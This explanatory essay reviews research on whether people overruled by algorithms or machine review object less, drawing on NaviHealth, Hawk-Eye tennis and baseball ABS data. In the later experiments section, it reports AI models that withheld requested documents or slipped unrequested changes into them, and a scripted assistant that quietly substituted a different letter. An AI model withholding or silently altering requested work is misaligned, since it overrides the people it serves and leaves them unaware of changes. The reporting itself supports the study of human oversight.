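# Does being overruled by an AI system make people less willing to object to it?

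## What it means to be overruled by a machine, and how dissent is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of assigning people, called overseers, to check an automated system's output and to correct or stop the system when it goes wrong. Overseers do this by disagreeing with the system, as when a nurse questions an alert, a caseworker departs from a risk score, or a judge releases someone whom a formula rated a bad risk. They can be overruled when an employer sides with the system, when a rule forbids departing from its output, or, in a few settings, when the system's decision is final. Many laws depend on people continuing to object under these conditions, but few studies have tracked whether people who were overruled object at the next opportunity.

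In 2021 an employee of NaviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home stays for American health insurers, argued twice that a patient on intravenous medicine should stay in rehabilitation. NaviHealth, which used an algorithm to predict when each patient would be ready to leave, still refused to pay for more days.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, found the complaint in internal messages. They also found that managers asked whether staff who kept trying to extend stays needed retraining. By 2023, they reported, NaviHealth wanted case managers to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days. Three former case managers told them that the company refused most requests for extensions and that staff did not always dare to ask. UnitedHealth, which owns NaviHealth, replied that medical directors, not the tool or any single target, decide coverage based on Medicare's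 criteria.

The evidence is limited to the recollections of three people, one of whom the company had fired. They seem to describe the full sequence, from being overruled to no longer objecting. But the refusals came with a performance target and the threat of dismissal, so someone who stopped asking may have given up hope or may simply have wanted to keep the job.

### Four experiences that look alike

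An override is a person's act of setting aside a machine's output. The NaviHealth employee attempted one, but a superior, a physician reviewer, refused it. The reviewer could have allowed the override, and the algorithm had no power to block it. A written rule can also prevent an override. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, a nurse describes drawing blood after a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong, because ignoring it required a physician's approval (the hospital answered that its protocols are recommendations). In both cases the person faces an institution as well as a machine, and being overruled mostly teaches them how that institution treats objections.

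In professional tennis, the machine's ruling directly replaces the official's. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that the men's tour adopted from 2006. Officials call a ball in or out without seeing any computer assessment. A player may then challenge the call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs the ball's path, shows on a large screen where the ball landed. If the screen contradicts the official, the call is overturned in front of the crowd.

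A machine that only disagrees with a person leaves the decision to them. For example, a radiologist reads a scan, the software marks a different spot, and the radiologist decides. Most laboratory research on AI advice has this form. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Having the final say can make people stubborn. In the experiment behind *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), which examined people's concern for their image, participants rejected AI recommendations in favour of their own worse judgments. Studies like these therefore cannot substitute for studies of people who are overruled.

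Being overruled is different from learning, through later evidence, that one was wrong. In tennis, a reversal by Hawk-Eye is close to proof that the official erred, because its makers report an average error of 3.6 millimetres. An official who grows more cautious after a reversal may therefore have learned something true about line calls. In American nursing-home care, a case manager can be overruled without having been wrong. Ross and Herman report that insurers themselves or independent reviewers eventually reverse most denials of skilled nursing care in private Medicare plans, but that NaviHealth staff often never heard what became of the patient. A case manager who grows more cautious after a refusal may have learned something true only about the company.

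### Who oversees whom

Tennis also differs from the other settings in that the official acts first and the machine reviews the decision. In hospitals, courts and military targeting, the machine is supposed to propose and a person to review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under its Article 14, as Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, overseers should understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it when necessary.

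Research casts serious doubt on people's ability to oversee algorithms, even before an algorithm overrules them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that most research suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies call for, so the policies provide false security and shift blame onto low-level staff. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also warns that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes. Gaube and colleagues consider the most critical design to be one that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

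One way to object to a machine's output is to use an override right, which is formal permission to set that output aside. People may be able to override without conditions, only with a stated reason or a superior's consent, or not at all. The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them towards choices they thought were not in patients' best interests. Becker's Hospital Review reports that, of that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed a physician's or supervisor's permission, and 31% could not override it at all. Because the union was surveying its own concerns, the results don't establish how often hospitals impose such limits, but they do show that all three arrangements exist within one profession.

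The difference in direction limits what sport can teach. A line judge who calls a ball out is not disagreeing with a machine, since the machine has not yet ruled. Tennis can therefore show how the prospect of reversal changes a first judgment, but it provides no direct measure of dissent, meaning recorded or voiced disagreement with an output, whether or not it prevails. Its advantage is that the correct call is known, because Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed whether or not anyone challenged. With bail, as Almog and colleagues point out, nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court.

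### Why a fall in objections is ambiguous

Overseers who object less after being overruled may be discouraged, or they may have stopped making bad objections. Either change can reduce the number of objections by a similar amount.

Signal detection theory, a model psychologists developed for decisions under uncertainty, separates an overseer's dissent threshold from their discrimination. Each output arouses some suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some errors look fine and some sound outputs look odd. The overseer objects when suspicion passes the dissent threshold, which is how sure they must be that the machine is wrong before objecting. Discrimination is "how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer", in the words of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the model to language models acting as overseers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in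 *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same framework for people who check AI for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

Two proportions suffice for the calculation. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs to which the overseer objects, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right outputs to which the overseer objects. With the standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, discrimination (d′) and the threshold (c) are

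$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.60 becomes 0.25 and 0.10 becomes −1.28. A d′ of zero means the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A higher c means a stricter threshold for objecting, so the overseer objects less often to both wrong and right outputs.

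Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. At first the overseer objects to 60 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the 900 right ones. The hit rate *H* is then 0.60, the false-alarm rate *F* is 0.10, and the sensitivity d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Then the overseer loses some disagreements. If losing discourages the overseer, they might object to 40 wrong outputs and 36 right ones. *H* falls to 0.40 and *F* to 0.04, but d′ is −0.25 − (−1.75), which is still about 1.5. If the overseer instead learns from losing, they might object to 60 wrong outputs and 36 right ones, which raises d′ to 0.25 − (−1.75), or 2.0.

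| | Before | Discouraged | Has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 100 wrong outputs | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Objections to the 900 right outputs | 90 | 36 | 36 |
| All objections | 150 | 76 | 96 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 40% | 53% | 63% |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 870 | 904 | 924 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.53 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Threshold, c | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

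The discouraged overseer now looks better on the figures a manager would probably keep. Objections have halved, and a larger share of them are justified. Overall accuracy has also risen, because the overseer now leaves nearly all the right outputs alone, and these are nine times as common as wrong ones. But the number of errors that get through has risen from 40 to 60.

A higher dissent threshold is not bad in itself; its effect depends on how harmful missed errors are compared with needless objections. The discouraged overseer makes 54 fewer needless objections but misses 20 more errors, so the change does net harm if a missed error is more than 2.7 times as harmful as a needless objection. That seems likely in a hospital but may not be true in a warehouse. In the signal detection model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), greater readiness to accept the AI's advice improves the joint result when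 the AI is more accurate than the person.

The learner's threshold also rises, but by half as much. If this overseer had gained the same discrimination and kept c at 0.51, they would have objected to about 69 wrong outputs and 58 right ones, 127 in all. Better discrimination alone would have caught more errors and reduced the total only modestly. The further drop to 96 comes from the stricter threshold. Real overseers will often show both changes.

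This ambiguity arose in industry long before AI. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty, although the decline looks like failing attention. The paper adds that the remedies based on this diagnosis would have failed if the inspectors had become worse at telling faulty items from good ones. Similarly, training people who oversee an AI system to spot errors does little if they already spot them and say nothing.

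Workplaces seldom meet the method's requirements. Someone must establish which outputs were right, checking a sample of those the overseer accepted as well as those the overseer objected to. The formulas also assume that suspicion follows normal curves of equal spread for right and wrong outputs. Stanislaw and Todorov say that testing this assumption requires graded confidence ratings, not just yes-or-no decisions. The method fails when an overseer stops objecting altogether, the case of most interest here, because both rates are then zero and z is undefined. A common correction, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, replaces a count of zero with 0.5. In the example, this would give an overseer who never objected a d′ of about 0.7, only because the numbers of right and wrong outputs differ.

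Published experiments often do not report these measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not show whether they were right to agree. Thirteen measured over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, and eight measured under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Calculating d′ requires both. Twenty of the studies used lay participants. The reviewers also found little research on how reliance develops over time, which would be needed to detect any effect of being overruled.

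### Rival predictions

People may rarely object to an AI system because of automation bias, even if being overruled has not discouraged them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine misses, and it can be present from the first day on the job. A nurse trainer quoted by Becker's Hospital Review noticed it among new nurses, who often trusted the algorithm over their own observations. A low rate of objection is therefore weak evidence that being overruled had an effect. Stronger evidence compares the same people before and after they are overruled, or similar people who have and have not been overruled.

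Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* links it to feelings of responsibility and regret. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate it or to judge the timing of an action and its effect, which tend to seem closer together when a person feels in control of both. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which sense of agency fell as the level of automation rose.

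At least five things might happen to a person whom a machine, or an institution siding with it, has overruled.

1. *Learning.* The person finds out which judgments were mistaken and makes fewer of them, so d′ rises. This needs feedback that is both true and specific. A reversal on a stadium screen qualifies; an unexplained refusal from head office hardly does.

2. *Fear of another public reversal.* The person moves towards whichever error is less exposed, as tennis officials did by calling more close balls in, and as baseball umpires briefly did after overturned calls. For someone reviewing a machine, the exposed act is usually the override, so the dissent threshold rises while d′ stays put. Agreeing with the machine also gives cover, meaning protection from blame for having decided as it recommended. Making reversals private should weaken the effect.

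3. *Futility.* Objecting takes effort, and the person concludes that it changes nothing. The threshold rises here as well, but privacy would not help; seeing some objections succeed would. If futility lasts, the person may stop examining outputs closely, and then d′ falls too.

4. *Loss of felt responsibility.* If the decision no longer feels like one's own, there is less reason to check it, and d′ falls through inattention. The sporting version is the safety net: why strain to see the ball if the cameras will catch the mistake? A weaker sense of agency could also have the opposite result. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* argues that it threatens operators' acceptance of a system's decisions, which would mean more resistance, or a system that people switch off.

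5. *Greater care.* Knowing that a check is coming, the person concentrates harder and d′ rises. Learning would leave the same mark on the numbers, but the timing differs. Care can begin before the first reversal and should fade once the review stops, whereas a person who has learned should keep the improvement.

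## Tennis and baseball officials whose calls a machine can reverse

Sport offers the most direct field evidence of how people behave after a machine reverses their decisions. Officials make many similar calls in a single match, so researchers can look for changes in how they call across seasons and in the minutes after a reversal.

### Two kinds of reversal in tennis

The men's tour first let players challenge calls through Hawk-Eye in March 2006, at a tournament in Key Biscayne, Florida. Many other events adopted the system that year, though none on clay. Each player had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when it failed. Players rarely ran out, so officials worked under an almost constant threat of review.

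The consequences of a reversal in tennis depend on the original call. If a line judge treats an out ball as in during a rally, and a player challenges and Hawk-Eye shows the ball out, the challenger normally wins the point. If the judge calls an in ball out, the call stops the rally, which can't be resumed after the reversal. The chair umpire, who runs the match, then has to decide whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, and either awards the point or orders a replay. Players can dispute that decision too. A wrong "out" call therefore causes officials more trouble, even though both mistakes can lead to a public reversal.

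In the November 2026 version of their paper, Almog and colleagues compared officials' original calls in 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008. Players could challenge calls in 589 of these matches and could not in the other 109, but Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed in all of them. Nobody had logged the original calls, so the researchers worked them out from who won each point and whether play continued, and then restored the calls that challenges had reversed. To check that they had matched challenges to the right points, they watched recordings of 43 matches containing 144 challenges and found that they had matched 136 correctly.

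Officials under review called more of the closest balls in. They wrongly called in 8.6 percentage points more of the balls that landed up to 20 mm out (less than a third of a ball's width), up from about 25%. They wrongly called out 4.1 points fewer of the balls that landed up to 20 mm in. Each estimate is uncertain taken separately (p = 0.052 and p = 0.256, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if review had no effect). There is stronger evidence that errors shifted from balls that landed in to balls that landed out. The error rate on balls up to 20 mm out rose by 14.5 points relative to the rate on balls up to 40 mm in (p = 0.034).

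The paper also gives raw counts for a wider band, all balls within 100 mm of the line. The table below applies signal detection theory to these counts to roughly separate threshold from discrimination. An "in" call counts as a hit if the ball was in and as a false alarm if it was out.

| Balls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 2,622 | 14,190 |
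| Balls in that officials called out | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| Balls out that officials called in | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| All mistaken first calls | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.19 | 2.30 |
| Threshold for calling a ball in, c | 0.06 | −0.04 |

Officials became willing to call a ball in on less evidence, and they also became slightly better at telling in from out. The evidence for the improvement is weaker, because the raw counts ignore differences between the tournaments with and without review. After adjusting for such differences, Almog and colleagues estimated that mistaken first calls fell by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

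Even so, the estimate is useful evidence against the prediction that officials would take less care because the cameras could correct them. It is compatible with anything from a 2.7-point fall in errors to a rise of about half a point, so any general loss of care was small. For shots after the serve, errors fell by 2.3 points (with a standard error of 1.2). These shots average 83 km/h, compared with 150 km/h for serves, and officials may have paid closer attention where they had time for it to help. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, which are the hardest calls, the error rate rose by 7.3 points under review, from about 32%.

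### Why officials leaned towards "in"

Challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so calling a truly doubtful ball "out" carried less risk of a public correction. Officials who only wanted fewer reversals should therefore have called more balls "out". Their move towards "in" makes more sense if they were more worried about reversals of "out" calls, which can lead to arguments, than about reversals in general.

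An alternative explanation is that feedback taught officials to correct a bias. Before review, they wrongly called balls out more often than they wrongly called them in. But reversals alone would have done little to teach them to correct this, because challenges would have corrected both kinds of mistake almost equally often. At the original error rates, they would have reversed about 1.9 wrong "in" calls and 1.8 wrong "out" calls per 100 close balls. Officials may still have learned from replays or from each other.

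Pressure from the tour seems a less likely explanation. A leading official from the period told Almog and colleagues that the tour did not instruct umpires to call more balls in, and that it left Hawk-Eye's figures out of their assessments for the first couple of years. The researchers still cannot separate learning from embarrassment or from avoidance of the awkward remedy, because review introduced all three at once. They also cannot tell whether officials were reacting to a machine in particular, since human reviewers with the same powers might have had the same effect.

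The lean towards "in" also affects how much review benefits the sport. Without review, officials got 13.9 of every 100 close calls wrong. Challenges would have reduced that to 10.2 if officials had kept calling as before, but only 9.0 mistakes remained because officials also made fewer to begin with. But the mix had changed, with more wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls. Almog and colleagues calculate that if an uncorrected wrong "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, review is less valuable than it would have been had officials not changed their behaviour. That ratio would be odd in tennis but not in medicine, where a missed disease and a false alarm can do very different amounts of harm.

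### After a particular reversal

The comparison of matches with and without review shows how officials respond to the threat of being overruled. Almog and colleagues also studied how officials respond to an actual reversal, by looking within matches at balls that landed within 20 mm of the line. Officials called more of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye had changed an "out" call to "in", and fewer in after it had changed an "in" call to "out".

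Some of this might come from being challenged, whatever the result. The researchers therefore compared each reversal with challenges that had upheld the same kind of call. A reversed "out" call was associated with an extra shift of 11.5 percentage points towards "in" (p = 0.004), and a reversed "in" call with an extra shift of 6.7 points towards "out" (p = 0.078). The difference between these shifts may well be due to chance (p = 0.363). In another test, which added up the reversals in a match without subtracting the response to upheld calls, the reaction to reversed "out" calls was stronger than to reversed "in" calls (p = 0.032).

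These within-match figures may exaggerate the response because the calls counted as before a reversal include the reversed call itself, which was a mistake. Even an umpire who errs at random and never changes would appear to move towards "in" after a wrong "out" is reversed. The earlier calls must contain at least that one error towards "out", while the later calls contain only the usual number of errors. Comparing reversed calls with upheld ones removes only part of this distortion, since the upheld calls were right. The remaining distortion could be large, because an average match in the sample has only about five balls within 20 mm of the line.

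The paper does not mention excluding the reversed call from this test. A simple check would be to shuffle the order of the calls within each match and rerun the analysis, which would show how big a shift appears without any reaction from officials. Until someone does this, the comparison between matches with and without review is the better evidence that officials changed.

That comparison has its own weaknesses. Review was not randomly assigned to tournaments, and nearly all the matches without it came earlier. The data do not identify individual umpires, so the study measures crews and cannot compare the same umpire before and after review was introduced. Only six named events appear both with and without review. When Almog and colleagues restricted the comparison to those events, the 14.5-point difference shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152), although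 it stayed positive when they dropped any one event.

Many readers will know this research from a 2024 version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, which made stronger claims. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) still cites that version for the finding that Hawk-Eye review reduced overall errors on close calls, and for a model that attributes the lean towards "in" to the psychological cost of being overruled. The November 2026 version no longer supports either claim in that form. The raw fall in errors of 1.4 points is significant, but the adjusted fall of 1.1 points is not. The new version lists shame and embarrassment among possible mechanisms, and replaces the model of psychological cost with the calculation of what review is worth.

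### Baseball's challenge system

Researchers can now also study how officials adjust in baseball, this time with each umpire identified. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone, an imaginary box above the plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which uses Hawk-Eye cameras to check whether a pitch crossed the zone. The umpire still makes the first call. The batter, pitcher or catcher may immediately challenge it, the stadium screen then shows where the pitch went, and the ABS ruling is final. According to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

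MLB tested several versions over seven years before settling on the challenge system. In a 2024 league survey reported in *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026), 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% wanted the machine to make every call. Fans also liked challenges best, though 23% of them wanted full automation.

Reversals soon became routine for umpires. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that ABS overturned 54% of the calls players challenged over the whole first season. Richie Garcia, a former umpire, had told the Associated Press that he worried about the embarrassment, but a columnist at PressBox found that worry laughable, given how hard the job is. Evidence from tennis and baseball can't settle the disagreement because every reversal in both sports is public, so there are no private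 reversals for comparison.

Most mistakes still escape review. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* counted 10.9 missed calls per game in 2025. In the 1,974 games that Lee and colleagues studied, up to 24 August 2026, players made 8,447 challenges and ABS overturned 4,525 calls (53.6%), or about 2.3 per game. Even when a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged only 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31% to 65%. By mid-June catchers had won 59% of their challenges and batters 47%, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. An umpire trying to learn from reversals during a game therefore gets a small, biased sample of calls, selected by players who are trying to win.

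### A new system and a new strike zone

Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026, on which 141 umpires had called a ball or a strike. They modelled the chance of a strike call near each edge of the zone as

$$\Pr(\text{strike}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d+\alpha)/\sigma}}.$$

Here d is the pitch's distance in inches from the edge of a fixed reference zone, positive inside and negative outside. The umpire's own boundary lies α inches beyond that edge, so the umpire calls a strike half the time at d = −α. The quantity σ measures how gradually the calls change from ball to strike. In signal detection terms, α reflects the threshold, and a smaller σ means better discrimination.

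In 2026 the umpires' boundary was further in than the trend of the previous eleven seasons predicted at the bottom and on both sides of the zone, but not at the top. Umpires had therefore become more reluctant to call strikes, while their sharpness, σ, which measures how well they tell strikes from balls, stayed close to its trend. Near the edges, wrongly called strikes became a third to a half less common, depending on the type of pitch. Wrongly called balls mostly held steady, but rose by 36% for changeups, a slower pitch.

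After the change, umpires still called the largest strike zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when the batter had two strikes and no balls. They had also generally favoured famous batters, giving those with several All-Star selections a smaller zone than unknown ones, but that gap narrowed in 2026.

MLB changed the strike zone in the same season, so umpires who called fewer strikes may have been applying the new definition rather than reacting to the threat of reversal. The rulebook defines the zone by the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees, while the ABS zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. For many hitters, the ABS zone has a lower top and a higher bottom than the zone then in use, according to the MLB Players Association's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire-grading site Umpire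 Scorecards, treats the challenge system as a formal redefinition of a strike. The site warned that its accuracy figures might fall by a percentage point or two for this reason alone.

MLB had also begun to grade umpires more strictly a year earlier. Umpires used to receive credit for calling a strike on a pitch up to two inches off the plate. In 2025, as Sports Illustrated reported, the league cut that allowance to three-quarters of an inch, and catchers and pitchers noticed that season that umpires were calling more edge pitches balls. A linear trend fitted to the 2015 to 2025 seasons barely reflects a change that began in 2025, so the stricter private grading could explain part of the apparent response to public reversals in 2026.

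Lee and colleagues try to account for the new strike zone by measuring every season against the same reference and adding a term for the official definition in force. This helps, but every umpire came under the new rules on the same day, so there is no comparison group. The researchers therefore call the result a departure from the earlier pattern and do not claim that review caused it.

Umpires also improved during years when no machine could reverse their calls in major-league games. They got 84.1% of ball-strike calls right in 2008, when MLB introduced pitch tracking, and nearly 93% by 2023, according to FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2*. Losing challenges cannot explain that improvement.

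### How long one correction lasts

The zone does not change during a game, so comparing an umpire's calls before and after a ruling on the same day avoids the problem. Lee and colleagues took the first relevant ruling at each edge of the zone and looked at later pitches near that edge. If ABS turned a ball into a strike, the umpire's zone had been too tight there, and an umpire who responded to the correction should widen it, whereas a strike turned into a ball meant the zone had been too wide. As in the tennis study, the researchers subtracted any change that followed an upheld challenge.

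Umpires moved the boundary outwards after a "too tight" ruling (p = 0.014). They seemed to move it inwards after a "too wide" ruling, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.145). The movement was concentrated at the edge where the ruling had occurred. The researchers found no reliable change at the other three edges and no consistent change in σ. Taken at face value, these results mean that the umpires corrected their threshold locally.

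However, the reversed call causes the same problem as in tennis. It is a known mistake included in the "before" calls, and the sample has only about eight close pitches per edge in each game. The movement was local to the reviewed edge, but that does not solve the problem, because the reversed call was at that edge too. The methods section does not describe removing that call.

Lee and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this flaw. It covers the start of each umpire's next game, up to the first new reversal, so the reversed call from the previous game cannot distort the results. They found no evidence of an adjustment after either "too tight" rulings (p = 0.996) or "too wide" ones (p = 0.670). The simplest explanation is that umpires adjust for the rest of the game and then return to their usual zone, but some or all of the apparent adjustment within the game may not have been real. The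 next-game estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

Tennis officials' lean towards "in" lasted much longer than this. Before review began, the share of the closest balls that they called "in" had been falling by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Afterwards it rose at about the same rate, and the shift looked larger from mid-2007 on than in the first year and a half. An unrelated, gradual change in officiating could produce such a trend. But if review was responsible, the continuing possibility of reversal changed officials more durably than any single reversal did. This would make sense, because officials face that possibility on every call, while the embarrassment of a particular reversal fades.

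Baseball allows a further test of the threat of a challenge, because the threat is not always equal for both teams. A team that has lost two challenges can no longer contest a call in the first nine innings, while its opponent may still be able to. The fan site Razzball found that 17.8% of called strikes against a team's hitters were wrong and went uncorrected when the team had no challenges left, compared with 13.3% when it had both. That difference would arise even if umpires called every pitch as before, because the team could not appeal. The test is whether umpires' first calls also shift against the team that cannot appeal. According to Almog and colleagues' summary, *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, 2026) reports that uneven challenge pressure can move umpires' thresholds within a game. Such a result would be hard to explain by the new strike zone, which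 is the same for both teams.

### Who objects in these sports

Officials make their calls before the machine rules, whereas a doctor or judge who starts with a machine's output must decide whether to contradict it. The tennis result therefore applies to the doctor or judge only by analogy. Neither sport shows whether overseers would lean towards accepting a machine's output if they had to defend every objection but never an acceptance.

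In both sports, the players are the ones who object. They appeal to the machine against the official's call, so a player whose challenge fails has been overruled by a machine, though one that upheld a human decision. Baseball's records give some idea of how losing a challenge affects later ones. Lee and colleagues estimated each challenge's chance of success from what players could observe at the time. They then compared teams with two challenges left to teams with one, which during the first nine innings have already lost a challenge. At the same estimated chance, the two groups challenged at similar rates, except that teams that had lost a challenge did so somewhat less often when success looked likely.

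If losing an appeal to a machine quickly discouraged people, the gap would probably be larger. The comparison is loose, because the next challenge often comes from a different player, and a team with one challenge left has a sound reason to save it. Players also object under unusually good conditions. The rules entitle them to a challenge, they get a ruling within seconds, and more than half of challenges succeed. The NaviHealth case managers who stopped asking for extensions had none of these advantages.

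Officials have no way to contest Hawk-Eye, and it is accurate enough that they would rarely have grounds to. Clay courts are the exception, because the ball leaves a mark that an umpire could use as evidence against the system. Lars Graf, an experienced official on the men's tour, said the tour kept Hawk-Eye off clay in those years because "it might not agree with the mark the umpire is pointing at."

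## Experiments on who has the last word

When a sports league gives a machine the final ruling, it does so for everyone at once. Experimenters can instead assign the last word at random, letting some people but not others override a machine, or having an assistant obey some users and argue with the rest. Differences between the groups then come from the arrangement itself. But most of these experiments take less than an hour and end soon after the disagreement, so they are better at measuring immediate reactions than whether people object again.

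### When an assistant argues, or writes a different letter

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, came closest to having a machine overrule people. The 360 participants, American adults who had used AI chat tools before, played investors with $10,000 in a start-up. Each used an AI assistant to write a letter urging other investors to join, then sent it. When a leading investor later pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw their money and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

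Yang scripted six replies and assigned them at random. In one, the assistant wrote the letter. In four others, it held the letter back at first, either to challenge the decision or to ask whether the participant wanted its opinion. In the sixth, it provided a letter without comment, but the letter only suspended the investment.

| Assistant's reply | Sent the cancellation | Sent the assistant's suspension letter | Sent nothing | Ended up preferring suspension |
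|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% | – | 12% | 43% |
| Quoted the participant's own main reason for investing | 47% | – | 53% | 65% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55% | – | 45% | 57% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view | 61% | – | 39% | 57% |
| Openly objected | 60% | – | 40% | 60% |
| Substituted a suspension letter | 12% | 75% | 13% | 70% |

Participants whose assistant held the letter back could get it by repeating the instruction once. Even so, 45% of them sent nothing.

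The nuisance of having to ask again may explain much of what looks like people giving way to a machine. A polite question reduced sending about as much as open opposition did. The participants also seem to have been only weakly committed to the decision, since 43% of those whose assistant obeyed at once still ended up preferring suspension. A nurse who is sure an alert is wrong would presumably hold out longer.

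Few participants resisted the substituted letter because few seem to have noticed a disagreement. They rated how far the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.52 among participants with the obedient assistant. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they preferred suspension, but Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so they may have agreed with the change, missed it or accepted it later. A right to override the assistant doesn't help people who haven't noticed the change, unless the interface flags it.

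Real AI models sometimes withhold requested work or make changes nobody asked for. Yang had six models discuss a staffing decision with a simulated executive, who then reversed course and asked for a letter or announcement reflecting the new decision. The models withheld the document in 73 of 270 runs, and 71 of the 197 documents they delivered contained unrequested changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld it in 41 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. When Yang made the same requests without the earlier discussion, the five models tested delivered all 130 documents.

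The human experiment tested whether a machine's resistance stops people from carrying out a decision. It had no second task, so it can't show whether people who gave in once would give in sooner the next time. Yang excluded 125 people recruited during a fault on the platform, but including them hardly changes the results.

### Does working with AI lower or raise felt responsibility?

Two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about whether working with AI makes people feel less responsible for a decision.

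In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video the drone got into difficulty, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The right action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on separate seven-point scales.

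People left with only one action felt much less responsible than everyone else. The reported test statistic implies that the number of available actions accounts for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings, a large effect. But people with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from each other.

Nobody could have prevented the final crash, so having a choice seems to have mattered more than whether that choice was useful. But the one-action group also made better decisions in the first nine videos, so another possible explanation is that its members had caused fewer crashes to feel responsible for.

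It is unclear whether these participants shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract, judgments of the AI did not differ between groups. In the results section, however, they differed significantly between the one-action and six-action groups (p < 0.02), though the direction is unclear. Judgments of the developer did not differ significantly.

Participants could dissent by rejecting every action, but they did so in only 50 of about 2,800 decisions, 22 of them in the one-action group. A careful overseer would rarely have rejected every action, because doing so could not save the drone and the AI had left the right action available in nine videos out of ten. The experiment therefore tests whether losing a choice makes people feel less responsible, but not whether feeling less responsible makes them object less often.

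Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held an employee more responsible for a team's mistake when the other member was an AI system rather than a person. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake over loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system, and the story did not show which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

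When participants imagined themselves as the employee, they took 7 to 10 points more responsibility when working with an AI than with a colleague. When they judged someone else, the gap was 9 to 14 points. These effects range from small to fairly large (d from 0.24 to 0.71, where d is the gap in standard deviations). In the first study, participants took 41 points of responsibility when working with a colleague and 48, still only about half the blame, when working with an AI.

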